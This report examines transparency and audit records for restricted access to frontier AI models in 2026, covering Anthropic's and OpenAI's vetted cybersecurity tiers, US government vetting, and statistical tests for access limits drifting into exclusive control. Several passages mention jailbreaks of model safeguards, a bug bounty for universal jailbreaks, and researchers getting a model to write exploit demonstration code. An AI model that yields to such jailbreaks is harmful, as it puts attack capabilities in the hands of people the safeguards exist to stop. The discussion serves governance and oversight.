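# Transparency Reporting and Audit Trails for Frontier AI Access Decisions

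## Access decisions and what the public can see of them

Transparency reporting on frontier AI access decisions means publishing figures and records that show who may use frontier models, who may not, and on what grounds. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The leading ones are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks using other programs as tools. An access decision is a developer's or government's decision to grant, refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw someone's use of such a model, or of a particular version of it.

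Access decisions hardly matter for most AI models, because anyone with an account and a means of payment can use them. During 2026, however, two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, started to reserve their strongest models for people and organisations they had vetted, and the US government started to take part in deciding who gets access. The main reason they give is computer security. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it, but it can equally help a criminal exploit the flaw before it is repaired.

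A limit on access to a model is a safety restriction if it depends on the risk of misuse and loosens when somebody reduces that risk. If it instead serves the interests of those who decide, and persists after the risk has gone down, it is exclusive control. On any given day the two can look the same, because in both cases a few organisations have the model and everyone else does not. Drift is a gradual change from safety restriction to exclusive control, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Outsiders could watch for drift if decision-makers issued transparency reports (regular public reports of figures on how an organisation has used its powers) and kept audit trails (dated records of each decision, its grounds and who made it, which someone could use to check the figures). As of December 2026, outsiders have much less information than that.

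### One model, several levels of access

Access decisions depend on where a model runs. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models on servers that they or their cloud partners control. Users reach the models over the internet through accounts, which the developer can restrict or close. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives up that power because anyone can then run a copy, so access decisions almost always concern closed models.

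On those servers, the developer can add safeguards around the model. Some are part of the model itself, which is trained to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The developer can apply stricter classifiers to one account than to another without changing the underlying model. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Their system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and testing, describes them as two configurations of one new model, with Fable for general use and with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted (Anthropic, 2026).

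When a Fable user asks about a blocked subject, the question may go to another model instead of being refused. Fable 5 passed some high-risk questions to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that, with version 5.1, the company began to let Fable users search for software vulnerabilities. It still redirected penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system), the writing of exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and the scanning of compiled programs. It expected users of its coding tool to meet about 60% fewer interventions per session. A register of applications and approvals would not show this change, although it gave a great many people a new capability at once.

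Outside the blocked areas, the two versions perform almost alike. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current model, reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. For its two cybersecurity tests, it gives scores only for versions without Fable's restrictions, so outsiders can't tell how much performance a Fable user loses in cybersecurity, where the difference matters most.

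A capability tier is a level of access defined by a model and the safeguards active on it. A restricted tier is open only to approved people or organisations, and a holder is any person, organisation or government body with access to a given tier. OpenAI builds its restricted tiers both by relaxing refusals on its general models for approved users and by offering those users separate cybersecurity models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, that nobody else can use.

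Customers can also benefit from a restricted model without having direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot prompt the model. Anthropic reasons that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model, whereas a finished patch is hard to abuse. Anyone who publishes a count of those with access to Mythos 5 would have to state whether it includes these customers.

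### Applying for a restricted tier

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers the most detailed view of how these decisions work. It is a trusted access programme, which vets applicants for a restricted tier. Since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers, described on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*. All three now include Mythos 5.2.

Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals on a paid plan and organisations may apply for it. Red Team Access covers offensive work, such as penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. It is also open only to organisations, with up to 25 users.

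An individual has to show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has certain security controls, such as multi-factor login. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence that the applicant does security testing professionally. An established testing firm can offer one strong proof, such as a recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval.

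Anthropic runs the programme and issues the decisions. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation "in collaboration with the US government", but does not explain on that page how the two divide the work or whether officials can veto an applicant.

Access decisions have more possible outcomes than approval or refusal. An organisation that asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application, so a tally could count the decision as a grant, a refusal or both. Approval often changes nothing until the organisation's administrator assigns the tier to particular staff, and on cloud providers Mythos follows about five business days later. The default approval covers only security work on the organisation's own systems, and each service it wants to offer to customers needs separate approval. A refused applicant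 keeps access to the generally available models and may reapply after seven days.

Holders can lose access too. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its number of permitted users in either of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose the programme until it is back under the limit. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. (A ban from Claude altogether, on which the company publishes separate figures, is a different measure.)

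An October version of the same help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, listed considerations that might make an organisation ineligible. They included work outside defence, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic also wrote that it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By early December the list was gone from the page, though Anthropic may have moved it elsewhere. The page now contains a long account of what to submit but little about what would disqualify an applicant.

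### Project Glasswing and the life sciences programme

Anthropic first gave outside users access by invitation to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. On 7 April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but not the more than 40 others to which it also gave access. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort.

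Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 organisations and added approximately 150 more from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic explained the choice by the damage that an attack on each organisation's code could do, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This gives a reason for choosing the group as a whole, but it would not help a rejected water utility understand why another was accepted.

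The figure of 150 counts organisations to which Anthropic was extending the partnership, each of which still had to meet security requirements before receiving the model. Within a week, Axios reported that the company had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, and later that month Bloomberg reported that about 200 firms had access. Some of those organisations may still have been waiting to receive the model. Axios also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, which suggests that demand far exceeded the places available, though nobody has published how many organisations asked.

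Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, the highest tier. They need no new approval for current models, according to Anthropic's help page from that month. Newcomers to that tier go through the joint review with the US government.

Biology has a parallel scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Fable models block or redirect professional questions in biology and drug development, and the programme would give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Anthropic reported in *Expanding support for scientists* in late August that it had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply, but Anthropic's product page does not list what the company checks. OpenAI discloses more about its equivalent. In *Trusted access for biology research*,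 it asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of the users, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, later Daybreak

OpenAI opened its cybersecurity programme before Anthropic did. It announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 organisations that had signed up, including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave the GPT-5.4-Cyber model to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, for evaluation.

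The programme is now called Daybreak and has two approved levels, which OpenAI describes on its help page. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, and companies, governments and individuals aged 18 or over may apply. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for vulnerability research. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI notes that some may have it as an exception. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires approval on top of Red.

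OpenAI reviews the requests itself. It weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This last factor leaves a lot of room for judgement and probably favours a large security vendor over a lone researcher. OpenAI states that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

The value of a Daybreak approval depends on which model is newest. An individual with Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but gets the same standard safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Sol. This can happen without OpenAI refusing or downgrading anyone, if it puts its next model on a higher tier. A report that counted only decisions about applicants would miss this change.

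### The government's part since June 2026

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

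The first government access decision to reach the general public was mandatory. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Officials feared that users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic objected that no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks perfectly, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in his field believed the action had a factual basis.

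The government partly reversed its restrictions on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He did not mention any change for Fable 5. For a time, approved organisations could therefore use Mythos, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, while the public could not use Fable. This difference was consistent with the stated fear that strangers would break Fable's safeguards, since Mythos went to vetted organisations. Outsiders could see that the government had loosened the restrictions, but not what had led it to do so. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its statement, and Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what steps the company had taken to satisfy the government.

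On the same day, OpenAI announced a limited preview of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, and AsiaOne reported that OpenAI had not named any of them. The company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default and expected a wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

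Both restrictions on general use have since ended. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the return of Fable 5 among its announcements, and OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards to users without special approval. Mythos 5, however, stayed limited to approved US organisations when the government lifted the June restrictions on both Anthropic models, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. In September, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to widen access in the US and abroad.

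Accounts differ on how much control government officials have over who gets access. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. One source linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

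The official's denial and the report could both be true, because approving a list of customers is different from approving a release. The denial is harder to reconcile with the events of June, when Anthropic needed a letter from the Commerce Secretary before it could restore anyone's access to Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges a government role in Specialized Access and in its life sciences programme. OpenAI mentions none on its Daybreak help page. There is therefore good evidence that the government has a say over Anthropic's highest tier, but the evidence for Daybreak rests on anonymous sources and the June preview.

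In August the White House showed companies the framework that the executive order called for at staff-level meetings, and decided not to publish it. Public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed at those meetings who spoke to Axios for its *Scoop*. By their account it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, defines neither of those terms clearly, and leaves out open models. During the 30-day review the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Those logs would be a kind of audit trail, but they would cover use of the model rather than decisions about who may have it. Axios found it unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether any foreign government could qualify. Companies outside the meetings did not know what the framework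 contained. By September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

Anthropic has meanwhile eased its own limits considerably. In April, only invited organisations could use a Mythos model. Since the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, an independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport has been able to apply for Defense Access to the newest Mythos model. The restriction to US organisations no longer appears on Anthropic's product page, but Anthropic has not announced there that the restriction has ended.

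### What each decision-maker publishes

Some of what the public knows about access holders comes from the holders themselves. In August the security company ArmorCode announced that it had joined the Cyber Verification Program, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the company now had verified access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A week later Anthropic described the programme as covering only Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to be added later. Holders have a commercial reason to announce an approval but not to specify its tier, and refused applicants mostly have a reason to keep quiet.

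The table shows what the decision-makers themselves had made public by early December 2026. "None found" means the item does not appear in the programme pages, announcements and press reports named above, though it may have been published elsewhere.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Detailed evidence list for the cyber programme; general description for Glasswing; none found for life sciences | Broad factors for Daybreak; verification requirements for biology | None found; August framework unpublished |
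| Counts of holders | Glasswing: about 50 in April, about 150 more invited in June; none found for the verification programmes | None found for Daybreak; roughly 20 customers in the GPT-5.6 preview, from press reports | None found |
| Names of holders | Eleven outside Glasswing partners; none found for the others | 17 organisations and two government testing bodies in April; none found for the GPT-5.6 preview | None found |
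| Refusals | None found | None found | None found |
| Waiting times | Cyber programme targets only: two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team (now running longer), none set for Specialized; no actual times found | None found | None found for partners; up to 30 days for the review of a model |
| Appeals | None found; cyber applicants may reapply after seven days | None found | None found |

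## How safety restriction and exclusive control differ in the record

Outsiders cannot see the motives of the people who make access decisions, and those motives are often mixed. A usable test for drift has to rely on facts outsiders can check, such as who applied, who received access, when the rules changed, and what reason the decision-maker gave at the time.

Under safety restriction, the applicants refused are those who pose a risk of misuse, such as those whose identity nobody can confirm or whose computers are easy to break into. Access widens as safeguards improve, and applicants who present the same risk get the same answer. Under exclusive control, the applicants refused are rivals, critics or those who lack political favour, and limits stay in place after the stated reason for them has gone.

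Drift is a change over time, so an observer needs figures from at least two periods to see it. A developer that refuses 90% of applicants in its first month may just be cautious with a new model. If it still refuses 90% a year later, when its safeguards are better and other companies sell equally capable models to anyone, caution is a much weaker explanation.

Published criteria help because an observer can compare decisions with them. Anthropic's security requirements for its Cyber Verification Program are stricter for tiers that permit more dangerous activity. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and the replacement of access keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outbound network traffic. These requirements plausibly follow risk, since access is easier to steal from an organisation without them.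 They will get stricter on 15 December 2026, when Defense Access starts to require phishing-resistant login methods. A stricter rule isn't a sign of drift if it addresses an identifiable risk. But an observer can't tell from the criteria whether Anthropic gives the same answer to two firms that both meet them.

### How a security limit can drift

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes one way drift can happen. Hurel wrote it while the June suspension of Anthropic's models was still in force. She borrows the term securitisation from security studies, where it means presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may settle it by exceptional means, without the usual debate, disclosure and oversight. Hurel accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security officials and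 that there are reasonable arguments for tiers. OpenAI was already releasing a model in stages in 2019. She objects that tiers have been introduced without accountability for who sets them, what published criteria they use, and what applicants can do if they are refused access. She expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

Each developer writes its own access rules. Hurel reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define it. The same security firm might therefore get top-tier access from one developer and a refusal from another, and an observer would struggle to tell whether the cause was favouritism or different rules.

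Hurel argues that gatekeeping shuts out all countries other than the United States, and that they will respond by building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. This overstates the exclusion in early June, when Project Glasswing was expanding to organisations in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Her claim fits the following weeks better, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. A limit based on nationality can still be a safety restriction, because a hostile government might force a company to hand over its access, but it is a crude one that excludes an allied country's power company along with an enemy spy agency.

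Hurel considers capture the more serious risk. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone with a government that can punish it, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government can also reward a developer, because trusted-partner status may help it win contracts. Officials could therefore influence who gets a model without issuing an order. Hurel argues mostly from incentives and the sequence of events, and does not document any case in which a particular applicant was refused on political grounds. But if she is right, a developer's report could reveal favouritism that began with officials who do not appear in it.

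### The argument for regular reports

The case for transparency reports on access decisions depends on three premises:

1. Safety restriction and exclusive control leave different records.
2. Decision-makers can publish the data in which the differences appear.
3. A decision-maker that has drifted cannot cheaply fake a clean record.

Regular reports should help outsiders notice drift if all three are true. If any is false, the reports may do harm, because people will take comfort from figures that mean little.

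Reports that give only total approvals and refusals can hide whether a developer refuses competitors more often than other applicants. Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, each receive 1,000 applications for a restricted tier, approve 800 and refuse 200. Forty of the applicants to each developer build competing AI models. Alder refuses eight of those competitors and 192 other applicants, which is one in five of each group. Birch refuses all 40 competitors and 160 others. Their published totals would be identical, but a breakdown by type of applicant would show the difference.

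Birch might reply that its competitors really are riskier. This is a serious objection to the idea that the two conditions leave different records, because riskier applicants and rivals may be the same organisations. Distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, is an example. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it added a classifier that detects distillation attempts and passes those requests to a weaker model. It explained that it had found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, and that the copies could reach the public without safeguards. That is a real risk of misuse, but a company that cared only about its lead would also want to prevent such copying.

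An observer can still look at how a developer treats competitors who present little risk and applicants who present a lot of risk but compete with nobody. If Birch refuses a small AI firm that wants to scan its own software and accepts monitoring, but admits a consultancy with weak security, rivalry explains its decisions better than risk does. The breadth of a restriction matters too. Anthropic's classifier redirects suspicious requests and leaves the rest of the account working, whereas a ban on every competitor blocks far more than the uses that risk distillation.

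Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, was among the launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April. This is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic shuts out rivals, because Google was already a business partner that sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. OpenAI was not among the named partners, and outsiders do not know whether it asked to join. Some programmes may have too few low-risk competitors among their applicants for anyone to tell whether risk or rivalry explains the decisions, and in those cases the objection stands.

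Limits that outlast their reason are also hard to identify because each new model brings a new reason. Anthropic released four restricted Mythos models between April and November 2026. The newest Mythos will keep being restricted whether the purpose is safety or exclusive control, so a more useful test is when a fixed level of ability becomes widely available. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, attackers could get such abilities elsewhere between December 2026 and June 2027. A limit on April's level of ability that was still in place after that would need a new justification.

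Another objection is that decision-makers may be unable to publish the relevant data, because the most informative details are often the most sensitive. An exact reason for refusal could show an attacker what to fix before reapplying. In the US executive order of June, even the threshold that brings a model under the framework is classified. However, an observer needs less detail to find a pattern than to judge a single case. An attacker who read that 30 applicants failed for weak security controls would learn nothing beyond what the published requirements already reveal. Hurel proposes only that developers and governments agree now on minimum disclosures, including what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires, and leave formal standards for later. She contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 set out publicly when officials may demand documents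 from a developer or evaluate its model. Still, I expect even broad categories to be hard to publish for a tier with a few dozen holders and a classified threshold.

A developer could easily fake its reasons by recording every refusal of a competitor as "insufficient evidence". Outcomes and dates are harder to falsify because the applicants know them. If Birch reported that it had approved ten competitors, 40 firms would each know that it had refused them, and some might talk. Birch could improve its figures by admitting a few harmless competitors, but it would then lose some of the exclusivity it wanted to protect. It could more easily approve competitors only for the lowest tier and count them as approved. The premise is therefore fairly strong for outcomes, provided that the report separates the tiers, but weak for reasons unless someone can inspect the underlying records.

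### How much each indicator should change an estimate

Even an honest report will rarely show conclusively whether a developer has drifted, so an observer has to combine several imperfect signs. Suppose that, before seeing any figures, an observer puts the probability of drift at 10%, which means 10 of every 100 such developers would have drifted. Suppose also that a warning sign, such as refusing competitors more often than equally risky applicants, appears at 60% of developers that have drifted and 20% of those that have not. The sign would then appear at 6 of the 10 drifted developers and 18 of the other 90. Of the 24 developers that show it, 6 have drifted, so seeing the sign raises the probability of drift from 10% to 25%.

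The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The indicator triples those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Three independent indicators of the same strength multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 9, or 75%.

Independence is a demanding condition. It requires that, among developers that have drifted, those that show one indicator are no more likely than the rest to show another, and that the same holds among developers that have not drifted. Suppose an observer finds that Birch refuses most competitors, that few of its holders are competitors, and that competitors file most of the complaints. All three findings may come from the same 40 refusals. If they repeat each other, they count as one indicator and the probability stays at 25%. Most real sets of indicators would fall between full independence and complete repetition. A better set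 would draw on separate decisions, such as how the developer treats competitors, how it treats published critics, and how long a limit stays in place after the developer has met its own condition for lifting it.

Reassuring results count as well. The warning sign would be absent at 4 of the 10 drifted developers and 72 of the other 90, so its absence lowers the probability of drift to about 5%. Someone who checks 20 such indicators at a developer that has not drifted should expect about four to look bad by chance, and reporting only those four would mislead readers. Choosing the indicators before the figures come out protects well against this.

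Faking weakens the evidence whether the sign is present or absent. If half of the drifted developers that would have shown the sign hide it, it appears at only 3 of the 10. Seeing the sign then raises the probability of drift to about 14% instead of 25%, and not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 9%.

The starting figure of 10% and the factor of three are illustrative assumptions. Access programmes of this kind are less than a year old, so there is no track record for estimating how often they drift.

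### Anthropic's June conditions and what followed

Anthropic's statement of 2 June 2026 can be tested against later events because it gave a condition for releasing Mythos-level abilities generally. The company said it would first need "highly robust safeguards" against misuse for cyberattacks, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It also made promises about the period before general release. The table compares the statement with events up to early December.

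| Anthropic's statement on 2 June | What followed |
|---|---|
| General access to Mythos-level abilities once safeguards are highly robust | Fable 5 opened to everyone on 9 June, with most cybersecurity work blocked; later Fable models are also open to all |
| Further growth of Glasswing, in the US and overseas | Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for a set of US organisations only; Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organisations in September |
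| A larger Cyber Verification Program that gives Mythos-class abilities to many more organisations | Applications for Mythos 5.1 opened on 6 October; no count of holders found |
| A forecast that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools | No figures found |

Anthropic declared its safeguards robust enough for general release seven days after writing that they did not yet exist. It cited a bug bounty in which outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to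 a public release in less than three months.

Anthropic had a ready excuse to delay release and keep the model for favoured partners, but it did not use it, which is evidence against exclusive control. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards met the condition, because the June statement did not define "highly robust". Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so they may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or it may have lowered its standard to suit its release date. A published threshold, such as a number of hours of expert testing without a universal jailbreak, would have let outsiders tell which had happened.

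The release also left out the offensive cybersecurity ability that had caused the restriction. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Security teams that needed this ability waited about four months for the larger verification programme they had been promised. Anthropic wrote in August that Mythos-class access would follow, and it did, with Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also reported the change. The same arrangement applies to the newest models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price of Mythos has also fallen by about two thirds since April. These changes are in the direction we would expect if access was restricted for safety.

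The government's part of the record is more mixed. It suspended both models in June after a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the government treated like cases differently by restricting one developer for something its competitors' models could also do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check it. On the other hand, the government lifted the controls after 18 days, soon after Anthropic had addressed the stated reason for them by training a classifier that blocked the technique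 in more than 99% of cases.

The limit on foreign partners lasted longer, and Anthropic did not explain the delay when the controls ended on 30 June. A way around Fable's safeguards is very unlikely to have been the reason, because Anthropic had deliberately lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos. Officials may have had sound security reasons for withholding the less restricted model from foreign partners, but because no reason was published, outsiders cannot check whether the limit stayed in place after the reason for it had ended.

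These findings should not be combined into one estimate because they concern two decision-makers. Anthropic's own decisions mostly lower the probability that Anthropic has drifted. The unexplained limit on foreign partners is mainly evidence about the government. It raises the probability that the government has drifted, by an amount that depends on how often officials keep good reasons secret. The largest gap in Anthropic's record is still the number of organizations with access. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 mentions only "a set of vetted organizations", which could mean 300 or 30,000.

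## Counts of requests, grants, refusals and revocations

Outsiders can learn little about how a developer treats the organisations that ask for access from the number of holders alone, even if that number is exact. Three hundred holders could be nearly everyone who wanted a restricted model, or a tenth of them. To tell which, outsiders need to know how many organisations reach each stage, from wanting to apply to keeping access long term.

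The table shows one year of an invented programme in which 2,000 organisations want the top tier. The developer decides every complete application before the year ends.

| Stage | Drop out here | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Want access | | 2,000 |
| Never apply | 600 | 1,400 |
| Leave the application incomplete | 250 | 1,150 |
| Withdraw before a decision | 150 | 1,000 |
| Receive a refusal | 200 | 800 |
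| Receive only a lower tier | 300 | 500 |
| Lose the top tier by the end of the year | 50 | 450 |

The developer could truthfully advertise a grant rate of 80%, because 800 of the 1,000 organisations that got a decision received some kind of access. But only 500 got the tier they wanted, which is 50% of those that got a decision, 36% of those that applied and 25% of those that wanted access. By the end of the year, 22.5% of those that wanted access still had the tier they wanted.

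These rates depend heavily on how partial grants are counted. OpenAI decides how much access each approved request brings, so it could count a testing firm as approved even if the firm needed to write exploits and got help only with defensive work. A table comparing the tiers requested with the tiers granted would show how often this happens.

### Organisations that never apply

A company that wants to build Anthropic's cyber capabilities into a product for its own customers can't apply yet. It can only select "Express interest" on a page where Anthropic promises to get in touch when product applications open. Anthropic has not refused such a company, however long it waits. Anthropic also excludes free-plan users from the programme, and an undated version of its help page warns that some third-party coding tools do not take part.

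OpenAI has told organisations whose accounts also serve outside customers to talk to their OpenAI contact before applying. It sensibly wants to keep restricted access away from customer-facing traffic. But if the contact says an application would fail, the organisation probably won't apply, and OpenAI will have no refusal to count.

Potential applicants also stay away because they expect to be refused. If competitors hear that a developer has refused every other competitor, most will stop applying, and the number of refusals will fall even though the developer is no more open than before. A falling refusal count is therefore ambiguous unless applications from the same group hold steady. Developers could count forms that applicants started and never submitted, but only a survey of eligible organisations would reach those that never opened the form.

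### Invitations and lobbying

An invitation-only scheme produces no refusals, because nobody formally applies. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself and declined to name those it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It did say it would next favour providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. These priorities follow the scheme's stated purpose, but nobody can check how Anthropic applied them without a list of candidates.

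Many organisations asked for access to Mythos Preview even though they had no formal way to apply. Axios reported two months of lobbying, at the end of which Anthropic still could not give a date for a formal application programme. This lobbying is weak evidence of favouritism, because an organisation with no form to fill in can only call someone. But it does help organisations that already have contacts at Anthropic, which probably include large security vendors with account managers there but not rural water utilities.

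Even a government agency can be hard to place in the funnel. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend federal networks. Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported on 11 June that officials had considered having the agency use Mythos to scan those networks. Six days later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that CISA had received the model about a week earlier and still had no clear guidance from the White House. CISA may have had access while officials were apparently still discussing whether it should. These accounts do not make clear whether CISA applied for access, Anthropic offered it or the White House decided to provide it.

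A developer could count informal requests by logging each one with its date, the type of organisation, the access tier requested and the outcome, including "no reply". The log would miss conversations that nobody wrote down, but it would give an invitation-only scheme an approximate total for calculating grant and refusal rates.

### Fixing the denominator

The simplest way to set a fixed denominator is to follow a cohort. The developer takes every organisation that first asked for a given tier in a set period, such as January to June, counts each one once, and reports their outcomes as of a stated date. Organisations without a decision stay in the total as open cases.

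Counting each organisation once matters because Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If an organisation is refused three times and accepted on the fourth attempt, the grant rate is 25% when the developer counts applications and 100% when it counts applicants. Neither method is wrong, but a developer that switched from counting applications to counting applicants could report a much higher grant rate without changing any decisions.

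Unlike grants and refusals, revocations should be measured against the number of access holders, because only holders can lose access. If a developer revokes access for 20 of 400 holders in one half-year and 40 of 1,600 in the next, the count doubles but the rate halves from 5% to 2.5%.

Revocations are also hard to define. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that during the June pause of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU agency ENISA lost its access. Cisco might therefore appear in a count of revocations by model but not in a count by organisation.

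When the government partly lifted its order, it gave more than 100 American organisations access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Nobody has published how many had used the model before the pause, so outsiders can't calculate what share regained access. A useful revocation count would give the model, the party that ordered the change, and the number of holders who later regained access. It would also separate withdrawals for misuse from automatic suspensions, such as those that Anthropic imposes on organisations with too many users.

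### A better total and a worse outcome

A total can hide how one group fares, as it did for Alder and Birch, and can even improve while that group does worse. Suppose a developer called Cedar receives applications from ordinary organisations and from competitors that build their own AI models.

| | Ordinary applicants | Competitors | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 720 of 900 approved (80%) | 80 of 100 approved (80%) | 800 of 1,000 approved (80%) |
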